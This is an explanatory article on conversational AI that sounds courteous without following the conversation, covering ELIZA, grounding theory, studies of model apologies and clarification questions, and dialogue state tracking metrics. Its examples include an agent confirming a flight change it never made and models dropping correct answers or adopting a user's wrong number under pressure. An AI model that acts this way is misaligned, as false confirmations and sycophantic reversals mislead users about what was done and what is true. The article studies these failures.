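# Fluent, Courteous Replies Without Comprehension in Conversational AI

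## What does it mean to reply well without following the conversation?

Conversational AI is software that people talk or type to in ordinary language. Systems that only answer are usually called chatbots, while those that can also act, for instance by changing a record in a company's database, are called agents. Nearly all current systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue writing one word or word fragment at a time. These models are fluent, meaning that the wording of their replies is natural, well formed and socially appropriate. But a system can reply fluently even when it has lost track of what the user asked for or what it has done so far.

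Suppose a customer booked on a Friday flight asks the airline's agent to travel on Saturday instead. The agent thanks the customer warmly and confirms that the trip is now on Saturday, but the airline's database still lists the departure day as Friday.

The wording of that reply is faultless, but it doesn't show whether the model registered the change or whether the booking was updated. The model may have lost the change and echoed the customer's last message, because thanks and a confirmation usually follow such a message. It may have registered Saturday but never sent the instruction to the database. Or it may have sent the instruction, received an error and written the confirmation anyway. In each case the customer reads the same sentence and turns up a day late, but an engineer would have to fix a different fault.

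For testing, comprehension can be given a working definition as state tracking, which means keeping the conversation state correct as the conversation grows and acting on it. The state consists of the requests in effect, their values, and what the system has done about them. After the customer's message, for example, Saturday has replaced Friday as the departure day, and the system has not changed anything yet. A tester who wrote the conversation knows the correct state at every turn and can compare it with the model's answers to direct questions and with the database, without having to judge whether a reply sounds understanding.

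This definition doesn't cover consciousness, or whether the word "Saturday" in a model's output means anything in the philosopher's sense. Passing a test based on it shows only that the system followed these requests. A paper form with a box for the date also keeps track of a date, and nobody thinks the form understands it. A failure is more informative, because a system that has the wrong day has lost that part of the conversation on any theory of meaning. The definition also fits some conversations badly. Someone writing about a bereavement may have made no request, which leaves a tester little to check beyond who died and when.

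Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues warn in *Conversational Grounding in LLMs*, a conference poster from August 2026, that task success alone can be an ambiguous signal of mutual understanding. If a customer asks to move a Friday flight to Saturday and then back to Friday, an agent that ignores both messages still ends up with the right booking.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, is the classic example of a system that gives courteous replies with almost no comprehension. Weizenbaum (1966) describes the whole mechanism in *ELIZA*. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which carry a rank, and picks the highest-ranked one. It tries the patterns attached to that keyword until one fits, splits the sentence according to the pattern, and inserts some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. For "It seems that you hate me", the pattern is (0 YOU 0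 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The reply frame is "What makes you think I 3 you", where 3 stands for the third piece, which is "hate" here but could be any other word.

Sympathy works the same way. In ELIZA's best-known script, which imitates a psychotherapist, the words "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick" trigger a reply that begins "I am sorry to hear you are" and ends with the user's word. "I understand" is the last of four stock replies to "yes". Because the program uses these replies in order, "I understand" appears after about every fourth "yes", whatever the user was agreeing to. "I am not sure I understand you fully" is equally empty, because it is one of the remarks ELIZA prints when it finds no keyword.

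ELIZA did keep a small record. When "my" was the top keyword, the program stored a rewritten copy of the sentence, which it could print later when an input contained no keyword. At the end of Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come to talk. The program drew this reply, which looks like insight, from a simple queue of old sentences. It had no step for revising them, so it could have brought up the boyfriend even if the user had taken back the remark about him.

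Weizenbaum wrote that the test of understanding was the ability "to draw valid conclusions from what he is being told", not the ability to keep a conversation going. If a user says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife, a better program than ELIZA should tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced, which is a small problem in state tracking. Weizenbaum also saw how much the user contributes. If a psychiatrist answers a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Some of ELIZA's users were very hard to convince that it was not human. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) says that Weizenbaum had set out to study this kind of confusion, but the program's fame spread it. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) recounts that in 2021 Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found what appeared to be a complete copy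 of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers.

Anyone can read ELIZA's rules and see that its "I understand" has no connection to understanding. A language model has no handwritten rule that ties the phrase to a keyword. It learned the phrase, and it computes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so the customer's "Saturday" could influence what comes next. A model that produces the phrase may or may not be following the conversation, and the phrase alone isn't enough to tell.

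### Evidence of understanding between people

Psychologists have studied how people handle the same difficulty with one another. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that the content of a sentence becomes shared only when speaker and listener mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant, well enough for current purposes. They called the process of reaching this belief grounding. (Researchers also use "grounding", separately, for the linking of words to things in the world.) A contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it.

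In one recorded conversation about a man's time off, A asks how much Norman gets off, B says "pardon", A repeats the question, and B replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". They both have grounds to think B understood the question only when A accepts that answer. If B had said "about six hundred pounds a month", A would have seen the misunderstanding at once.

Clark and Schaefer listed five types of evidence, which they graded "roughly from weakest to strongest". The flight examples in the last column are invented.

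| Evidence, weakest first | What the listener does | In the flight conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps attending, with no sign of trouble | The agent stays in the chat |
| Relevant next contribution | Goes on to whatever should come next | "Morning or evening?" |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" or "yeah" | "Got it, thank you!" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | "So you leave a day later than planned." |
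| Display | Repeats the speaker's words | "Saturday instead of Friday." |

The order is less certain than the table suggests. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discussed the three most common forms of evidence (acknowledgements, the relevant next turn and continued attention) without repeating the five-step ranking. They described a relevant next turn as usually excellent evidence, although the 1989 list puts it below a bare "uh huh". Norman's case helps to explain why a relevant next turn can be good evidence, because an answer has content that can be wrong in a way the other person notices.

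David Traum, who built early computer models of grounding, wrote in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration* that there was little evidence for their ordering of the signs of understanding. He thought demonstration was usually stronger evidence than display, because repeating words proves only that the listener perceived them. He also pointed out that a relevant next turn may be a sign of obliviousness if it would have been just as relevant had the other person never spoken. For example, "Would you like a window seat?" is a sensible question whether the customer has just moved to Saturday or is still flying on Friday.

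ELIZA supports his point. When the user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program answered "Your boyfriend made you come here". This reply is almost a verbatim display, the strongest evidence of understanding on the 1989 list, yet ELIZA produced it by swapping a few pronouns. Between people, a display catches mishearing. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back over 70% of the time. A program that receives typed text can't mishear it, so its display doesn't serve that purpose.

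So a better way to judge evidence of understanding is by how easily a listener who was not following the conversation could have produced it. An acknowledgement is weak evidence because it fits almost any remark. A correct paraphrase that needed some inference is strong evidence, and so is an action that would be right only if the listener knew the current travel day. In his introduction to *Conversational Grounding in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a workshop booklet from the European summer school ESSLLI, Traum wrote that without such evidence one party may assume common ground that does not exist. The customer who closes the chat expecting to fly on Saturday has made that assumption.

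### What distracted listeners still do

Experimental evidence shows which responses people still give when they stop following a conversation. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) had students tell a stranger about a close call from their own lives, and sorted the listener's responses into two kinds. Generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", would suit nearly any story. Specific responses, such as a wince, a look of fear, or a phrase that completes the narrator's sentence, fit a particular moment in the story being told. Analysts who did not know the hypotheses agreed on the sorting at least 95% of the time.

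In the first experiment, 29 listeners attended to the story while ten others had to count the days until Christmas. During the first minute, the attending listeners averaged 13.3 generic and 3.8 specific responses, and the counting listeners averaged 6.1 and 0.3. Because counting days takes a listener out of the encounter almost entirely, the second experiment used a subtler distraction. Twelve listeners had to press a hidden button whenever the narrator said a word beginning with "t", which made them attend closely to the words but kept them from following the meaning. Another twelve listened so that they could summarise the story. The button-pressers still gave generic responses at 80% of the normal rate, but they gave only 0.08 specific responses a minute, less than 5% of the normal 2.21.

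In one session, a logger described running from a falling tree until its tip clipped his foot "like a whip", and his distracted listener gave a slight nod and a smile. Narrators told their stories worse to distracted listeners. Raters counted an average of 2.25 faults in the endings, such as trailing on or explaining why the danger had been real, compared with 0.40 when listeners were attentive. *The Distracted Ear*, a later study of 30 pairs, found that more specific feedback went with better storytelling when the listener was not distracted.

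In the second experiment, listeners who were following the story gave generic responses about 1.25 times as often as distracted listeners did, and specific responses about 28 times as often. The second ratio is fragile because the reported mean and spread are consistent with one distracted listener giving about one specific response a minute and the other eleven giving none. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between the drop in generic responses and the drop in specific ones, which Bavelas and colleagues attribute in the second experiment to uneven variance and the small sample. They also warn against treating nods as a sign of inattention, since attentive listeners give mostly generic responses too. Still, they describe the distracted listeners' generic responses as well timed and appropriate, so a listener can evidently respond politely and at the right moments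 without following the story.

### How developers train chat models

A distracted person runs out of specific things to say, but a language model may not, because of how it is trained. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text to predict each next word $w_t$ from the words before it, adjusting its internal weights to maximize $\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$. Learning polite formulas improves these predictions, because people often write apologies after complaints. Keeping track of the facts also improves them, because the next word of a story often depends on who is where and what has already happened. Training therefore favours both abilities, but it does not guarantee that a model will acquire them together.

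Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. Next, in preference training, people or models used in their place compare alternative replies, and developers adjust the model towards the kind rated higher. A rater who sees only the transcript cannot look up the booking, so they can favour a false confirmation over a true one if it is more graciously worded. Where software can check a task's result, developers can also use a verifiable reward, which is a score computed from the final state of the database or other environment. The wording of the transcript does not affect this score.

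A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. Its information about a particular customer comes from the text so far, which the surrounding software supplies at each turn, and any notes or records the software adds. To act, an agent writes a request in a set format, known as a tool call. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The warm confirmation that a booking has been changed and the tool call to change it are therefore separate pieces of text, and unless a developer has built in a check, the model can write the confirmation without the tool call.

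## What do apologies, agreement and "I understand" show?

People establish shared understanding in conversation largely by asking questions and saying "OK" or "I see", which researchers call grounding acts. Language models have learned the wording for all of these acts, so the useful measures are whether models use them where a person would and whether the rest of the reply changes when they do.

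### Questions that models rarely ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds of grounding act. A clarification question checks what the other person meant. A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, in this study, is a turn that only signals understanding. They used 300 online conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write that turn instead.

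In one lesson, a student said they were the leader of their class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility. Its reply is warmer than the teacher's but would suit almost any kind of class leader, while the teacher offered a guess the student could correct.

On average, the models' turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of turns and clarification questions in 3.1%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of turns and asked no clarification questions. In the English lessons, however, it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

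A model could also ask the right number of questions in the wrong places. To check for this, the study used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of turns on which model and person agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and for acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. Two people doing the emotional support task reached only about 0.38, so there is often no single right place for a question, but the model was still far below that.

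The researchers then looked for the cause in training. They took Mistral 7B, a small open model, through instruction training and preference training, saving ten versions during each stage. Instruction training had no visible effect on agreement with people. During preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three acts (correlations with training time ran from −0.70 to −0.89). The preference data may explain the decline, since 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. After preference training, the model's acknowledgements matched the human supporters' less well even though they became more frequent, rising from 12.1% to 19.1% of turns.

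Those conversations came from crowd workers and volunteers in set roles. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary use, with logs from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It reported that models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request.

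The sixteenfold gap in follow-ups is stronger evidence of a difference between models and people than the threefold gap in clarifications. Both gaps compare models with their users, who have a different role in the conversation. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, but human assistants also clarified in only 2% of theirs in MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that models clarify enough, but the assistant's role may explain more of the threefold gap than the fact that the assistant is a machine. Human users made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as human assistants did, so the role can't account for the sixteenfold gap.

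Models tended to answer at length instead of asking. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They also used more acknowledgements than people did. Models often begin a longer reply with an acknowledgement, such as "I can help you write a story", but seldom reply with only "I see". The Rifts study counted these openings and the 2023 study did not, which explains why their results differ.

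Users did much of the repair themselves. Rewordings and corrections made up about 23% of their turns with models, compared with about 7% with human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the previous turn had also signalled one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Early misunderstandings therefore predict later ones but may not cause them, since a vague request or a demanding user could produce both.

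Shaikh and colleagues also used the WildChat logs to build Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. A model should respond to each with a clarification question, a follow-up or a plain answer. Seven models averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when a plain answer was enough and 2% of the time when it wasn't. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, but many people would prefer to hear the common causes first.

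The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of newer ones. The researchers took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in 1.6% to 10.8% of these cases. Newer models had come out by the end of 2026, but the tendency to respond without asking had clearly continued beyond the generation that Rifts tested.

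A model that doesn't ask questions may still be able to tell that something is missing. When Zhang and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B asked them in response to about 38% to 47% of vague requests, up from about 2%, but also in response to about 43% of complete requests. They read the increase as a suppressed ability surfacing, but the prompt made the model ask more without helping it recognize when a question was needed. Training did help it recognize this. After the researchers rewarded questions that recovered missing details, the same model asked questions in response to about 88% to 91% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. The simulated user always cooperated, which probably inflated these results.

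Even a well-placed question is limited evidence that a model has understood the user, because its answer can still be wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that users who have answered a model's questions may feel understood and check its answer less.

### Apologies that leave the answer unchanged

An apology seems like stronger evidence of understanding than "I see", because a person who apologises for an answer has usually reconsidered it. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested whether this holds for models. They wrote 210 questions in seven fields, including health, law, religion and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice.

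Each model answered each question once, and the researchers then added a challenge to that fixed answer. Depending on the task, the challenge disputed the facts, the evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with accepted knowledge, its right to give advice or the safety of the advice. Each type of challenge came in three strengths. For example, a mild factual challenge was "I don't think that's quite right", and a strong one was "That's completely false". The 14 models each replied to 2,310 scenarios, producing 32,340 replies in total. Llama 3.3 70B labelled every reply on four layers and separately recorded any explicit apology.

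| Layer | Possible labels | Main result | Agreement between two people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Maintained, modified, abandoned, replaced | 65.0% maintained, 18.4% modified, 15.1% abandoned, 1.5% replaced | 69% (0.54) |
| Authority | Kept by the model, passed to an outside expert or source, yielded to the user | 75.0% kept by the model | 82% (0.56) |
| Social strategy | Validates the user, neutral, resists | 85.1% validate, 2.3% resist | 89% (0.69) |
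| Support | Bare assertion, reasoning, general appeal to authority, named evidence | 55.9% reasoning, 12.0% named evidence | 70% (0.52) |

The 65% figure is less exact than it looks because it was often hard to tell whether a model had maintained its claim or modified it slightly. The two people who independently labelled 100 replies agreed on 97% of apologies (κ = 0.91) but often disagreed on this distinction. On replies where they agreed, the judge matched their claim label only 44.9% of the time, rising to 85.2% when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced".

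Models apologised in 32.7% of replies. They maintained the claim in 58.7% of those replies, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its answer in any way, since it raises the probability only from 35% to 41%. Models also apologised more often after strong challenges (42.4%) than after mild ones (22.5%), although a strong challenge such as "completely false" contains no more information about the answer than a mild one such as "not quite right".

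Models varied widely around these averages. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 maintained their claim in more than 85% of their apologetic replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B more often abandoned theirs when they apologised, but these three did so unusually often in general, so their apologies may not indicate much either. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Newer and larger models were not concentrated at either end of the range.

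A model that apologizes but keeps its answer has not necessarily failed, since it should keep a correct answer. The challenges came from templates that took no account of whether the answer was correct. Alnasser and colleagues had two other models check the first answers to the factual questions, and those models rated about 96% correct, so a model that kept its answer in that part of the study was nearly always right to do so. The explanations and advice were not checked this way because they have no single correct answer.

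A reply can state a correct fact but get the wording around it wrong. After a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model replied that the user was right, correctly repeated that it fell in 1989 and apologised for an error nobody had made. Another model said it was sorry if there had been a misunderstanding and repeated that element number 8 is oxygen, which is simply polite. In a third case, about frequent migraines, the model apologised and changed its answer, dropping its suggestion of over-the-counter painkillers and calling the symptoms a warning sign that needed a professional. A reader can tell the three apart only by comparing the claims before and after the apology, which adds no information to that comparison.

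Models deferred to an outside expert or source most often when giving advice. They did so in 57.3% of health replies and 49.4% of legal ones, compared with 5.7% for factual questions overall. Referring someone to a doctor can be sound, but "please consult a professional" fits nearly any medical complaint, so it is little evidence that the model understood the user's particular problem.

### Who repairs a misunderstanding?

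A chatbot can apologize without changing its answer, and when the answer does change, it can be because the user supplied the correction. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argued that chatbots manage conversational trouble this way. They drew on conversation analysis, the close study of how talk proceeds turn by turn, in which "repair" means sorting out a misunderstanding. In their view, a chatbot doesn't need to know what went wrong, because the text it works from now includes the user's hint.

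Pütz and Esposito's main example begins with a user telling ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT replied as if the violin had broken and said it was sorry. Pütz and Esposito then replayed the conversation with different next messages. When the user mentioned only small pieces of glass, ChatGPT switched to the bottle without acknowledging its mistake. When the user said that the bottle had broken, ChatGPT apologised for misunderstanding and described the accident correctly. But when the user said that "the other thing" had broken, it apologised and wrote that a bottle had been dropped, although the user had dropped a violin. Pütz and Esposito concluded that the successful repair was correct only by accident, because it depended on how much of the answer the user's correction contained.

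They also asked whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT answered no, citing 97 × 101 = 9797. Asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to yes. Asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to its first answer, with the same irrelevant multiplication.

The best reply to this argument is that better models don't simply follow the user's lead. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 short arithmetic problems, about half of them unanswerable because of missing or absurd information. They then asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested a wrong number ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). On answerable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers whichever question followed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 98%. If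 the models merely followed the user's lead, they should have changed many more of these answers.

Keeping an answer when challenged doesn't show understanding either, since GPT-4o also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers. On the unanswerable problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer "36" in 1,127 cases after the user suggested it. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still gave way often, keeping only 57% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" So the 2024 argument describes some models well, and others mainly when the conversation gives them no other basis for an answer.

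A second difficulty is that people also rely on each other's feedback, as in the conversation about Norman's time off, so using the other person's hint can't by itself mark a lack of understanding. Even ChatGPT's botched reply about "the other thing" drew partly on earlier text, since the user's correction never mentioned a bottle. The model had found the right object but lost track of what happened to it. Identifying this specific error in the conversation state is more useful than a general verdict on understanding.

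### Apologies and continued use

Users may respond to a model's apologies, whatever those apologies show about the model. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from conversations donated by 36 American undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. Of all the message types they coded, apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. The regression coefficient was 30.75, compared with 17.52 for help with applying theory, the next strongest predictor. The researchers suggest that students get a distinct satisfaction from seeing a failed exchange put right.

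This evidence is thin, because there were only 36 students and an apology usually follows a complaint, which means the student is still trying. The transcripts also suggest that correcting the error mattered more than apologising for it. When one student pointed out an overlap that ChatGPT had missed in a counting problem, it conceded the point and recalculated. Another student, who was debugging a program in assembly language, kept reporting that the fixes didn't work, and ChatGPT kept apologising without producing one that did. Ammari and colleagues report that when apologies recurred in this way, the student did not come back.

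In a third conversation, ChatGPT's courteous reply completely hid its misunderstanding. ChatGPT had wrongly told a student that a variable name in the programming language R could not begin with a dot. The student objected, "its fine its right", meaning that the name was valid. ChatGPT took this as praise for its own answer, thanked the student and offered more help. The student's wording was ambiguous, and a person might have misunderstood it too, but ChatGPT could have asked in one line what the student meant.

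### "Mm-hmm" or "stop"?

In speech, a signal of understanding also has to come at the right time. Full-duplex systems, which can listen and talk at once, must decide whether to stay silent, murmur "mm-hmm", interrupt, or stop talking when the user interrupts. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these systems on 912 cases, each with an instruction about when to speak. In some cases, the user made an encouraging noise while the system was talking, and the system was supposed to keep talking. In others, the user interrupted with a correction or a new request, and the system was supposed to acknowledge it and adapt.

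| System | Continued after encouragement | Acknowledged a correction or request |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | 97.5% | 5.4% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 94.2% | 5.4% |
| PersonaPlex | 90.0% | 35.8% |
| Moshi | 88.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini Live | 71.7% | 86.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | 40.0% | 9.6% |

A system that ignored the user would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Two of the six systems come close to that, so their high scores for continuing are no evidence that they recognised the encouragement. Only Gemini Live did well in both columns, which suggests that it could usually tell "go on" from "no, not that".

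Gemini Live also had the best overall score, 64.4%. Human participants heard the same conversations and chose the right action for the system in 89.6% of cases, though choosing from a list is easier than acting in time. Even Gemini Live rarely interrupted when told to, doing so in only 4.2% of cases where the user contradicted something they had said earlier.

The systems often gave suitable replies at the wrong time. A system told to murmur encouragement while the user spoke would wait until the user had finished, then give a good acknowledgement. By contrast, the distracted listeners in the experiments by Bavelas and colleagues nodded at the right moments in a story they weren't following. Tang and colleagues note that the systems' late replies can sound cooperative on a recording, even though the system has failed the test.

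## How is knowledge of the conversation measured apart from wording?

Researchers have long tested state tracking on systems that book hotels, restaurants and trains, where it is called dialogue state tracking. Bookings suit such tests because they have a limited number of fields and usually one correct entry for each.

### A hotel booking, turn by turn

Each task belongs to a domain, such as hotels or taxis. A domain has slots, which are the fields the task needs, and each slot takes a value, such as "centre" for the area of a hotel. After every user message, the tracker updates its belief state, a record of all the slots and values currently in effect. Many trackers work out only what has changed and carry the rest over. Other software turns the belief state into a database query, and the system bases its reply on the results.

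Here is an invented booking in four turns.

| Turn | What the user wants | Change to the belief state | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A four-star place to stay in the centre | area = centre, stars = 4 | Searches for places that meet both conditions |
| 2 | Free wifi as well | internet = yes | Searches again with three conditions and finds the Garden House |
| 3 | The Garden House, for three people and five nights from Monday | name = Garden House, people = 3, nights = 5, day = Monday | Looks for rooms from Monday |
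| 4 | To arrive on Tuesday instead | day = Tuesday | Looks for rooms from Tuesday |

Seven slots now have values. Suppose the tracker misses the last message and keeps Monday, which the user has since changed to Tuesday. The agent can still reply, "Of course, Tuesday it is. Thank you for letting me know!", but the software will book the room from Monday.

How bad this error looks depends on the score. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, define slot accuracy as the average accuracy of all slots, and joint goal accuracy as the share of turns on which every slot is right. For $T$ turns and $N$ slots, with $v_{t,s}$ the correct value of slot $s$ after turn $t$ and $\hat v_{t,s}$ the tracker's value,

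$$\text{slot accuracy} = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat v_{t,s}=v_{t,s}], \qquad \text{joint goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat v_{t,s}=v_{t,s}].$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct slot and 0 for a wrong one, so a single wrong slot makes the product 0. The dataset that Ye and colleagues used has 30 slots across five domains, and a slot that should be empty counts as correct if the tracker leaves it empty. On turn 4, the tracker therefore gets 29 of 30 slots right, which gives it a slot accuracy of 96.7% and a joint goal accuracy of zero. Over all four turns, its slot accuracy is 99.2% (119/120) and its joint goal accuracy is 75% (3/4). If the user then asks for the postcode and the tracker still has Monday, its joint goal accuracy on the fifth turn is also zero.

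Slot accuracy is high mainly because most slots are empty most of the time. A program that recorded nothing would score 84% on this conversation. Ye and colleagues tested eight trackers, whose slot accuracy ran from 97.0% to 98.9% and whose joint goal accuracy ran from 55.1% to 73.6%. The two ranges are consistent, because a tracker that got 1.15% of slots wrong, as the best one did, would have all 30 slots right on about 71% of turns if its errors fell at random.

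Average goal accuracy is a compromise that counts only the slots that should have a value. On turn 4 it gives 6/7, or 86%. It can still make a tracker look better than it is. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) reported a system with 87.5% average and 43.4% joint goal accuracy on the same test. *Beyond More Context* (2025) relies mainly on the joint score because the average is often close to its maximum. The joint score is severe, since it treats one wrong day like seven wrong slots, but a hotel room booked for the wrong night would probably be useless to the traveller.

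### Where the correct answers come from

The most widely used test conversations are in MultiWOZ, which Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected from pairs of crowd workers typing to each other. One played a tourist in Cambridge and the other played a clerk at an information centre. The name refers to the Wizard of Oz because the clerk was a hidden person doing the machine's job. The dataset has 10,438 conversations in seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police.

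The tourist received a task bit by bit. In one sample task, they had to book a four-star hotel in the centre for three people and then find an Australasian restaurant in the same area, or ask for British food if there was none. The researchers made some first requests impossible to meet so that the tourist would have to change a value. The clerk entered the requests in a web form, which kept its contents from one turn to the next and queried the database. The contents of the form became the label for the correct belief state, so the clerks labelled the conversations as they worked.

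Rastogi and colleagues built their Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) in the opposite order. Two programs, one playing the user, generated an outline of each conversation in formal moves such as "inform: location = Oakland". Templates turned the moves into stiff sentences, and a crowd worker rewrote the whole conversation in natural English, keeping the slot values exactly as they were. The labels carried over from the outline, so nobody had to work out the state from the finished conversation. The training set alone has more than 16,000 conversations.

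This makes labelling errors rarer, but a program decides the course of the conversation. *Where is the context?* (2020) contrasts this with MultiWOZ, whose clerks chose their own responses.

SGD also tests whether a tracker can handle a service it has never encountered. The tracker must work from a schema, which lists the service's functions and slots with a short description of each. Today's agents receive similar descriptions of their tools, a connection that *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) develops.

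### Errors in the labels

A clerk can forget a field or fill it in late while helping a tourist. For *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), Eric, Goel and colleagues had workers go through the conversations again, and changed over 32% of the state labels across 40% of turns. In one conversation, a user asked for a Turkish restaurant, but the label "Turkish" appeared only a turn later. In another, a clerk had entered "Thursday" as a train's departure time. The next version, *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020), changed the labels of a further 17.3% of user messages.

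Ye and colleagues then spent a month correcting the validation and test sets of version 2.1 themselves. They changed only 2.1% of the slot values, but this affected 41% of the turns because, as when trackers are scored, a single wrong slot makes the whole turn count as wrong. All eight trackers scored 5 to 17 percentage points higher on the corrected test set, although the training labels were unchanged.

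Ye and colleagues changed the labels on 39.7% of the turns in the test set. A tracker that gave exactly their corrected answers would score only about 60% against the old labels under exact-match scoring, which is roughly what the best systems scored on version 2.1 at the time. Trackers can score higher than this because some corrections only standardise spelling, which lenient scoring does not penalise, and because a tracker trained on MultiWOZ can learn its labellers' habits, such as recording "after 10:00" as 10:15. A general language model that has not trained on the labels has not learned these habits, so the errors probably lower its score more than a specialised tracker's.

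Even careful people can't settle every label. A user who says "the hotel does not need to have internet though" may want a hotel without internet or may not care. Ye and colleagues give this example and doubt that they fixed every error.

### Early evidence that wording and tracking come apart

Before large language models, researchers trained smaller networks to continue conversations. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, tested whether such networks' replies depended on what had been said. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on four sets of conversations. During testing but not training, they altered the preceding conversation in ten ways, such as reversing the order of turns, removing all nouns or shuffling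 the words within each turn.

They then measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options, under the model, for each word of the true reply. If a kind of damage barely raises perplexity, the model made little use of what the damage destroyed. On everyday conversations, the transformer had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words in every turn raised it by 0.15, and reversing the order of the turns raised it by 1.25. One recurrent network replied "How much is it?" to a conversation about buying a silk coat, and gave the same reply when the words were in random order.

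The results varied by model and task. On a synthetic restaurant-booking task, shuffling the turns raised the perplexity of the same type of recurrent network from 1.06 to about 42, but raised the transformer's by only 0.38. In a game where two players look for a mutual friend, removing all but the last turn raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.63 to about 31, so it had been using the earlier turns there.

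"How much is it?" would also suit almost any conversation in a shop. A model can predict such a reply well without knowing who said what, so the test measures both how much the reply depends on the history and how much of that history the model has followed. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two layers each, and learned only from these conversations. The study is good evidence that fluent replies don't require much tracking of the conversation, but it can't show how much tracking today's models do.

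### Language models as trackers

When ChatGPT appeared, researchers could ask a general model to write out the belief state. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, built a system that called the model three times per turn, first to identify the domain, then to list the changed slots, and finally to write a reply from the updated state and the database results.

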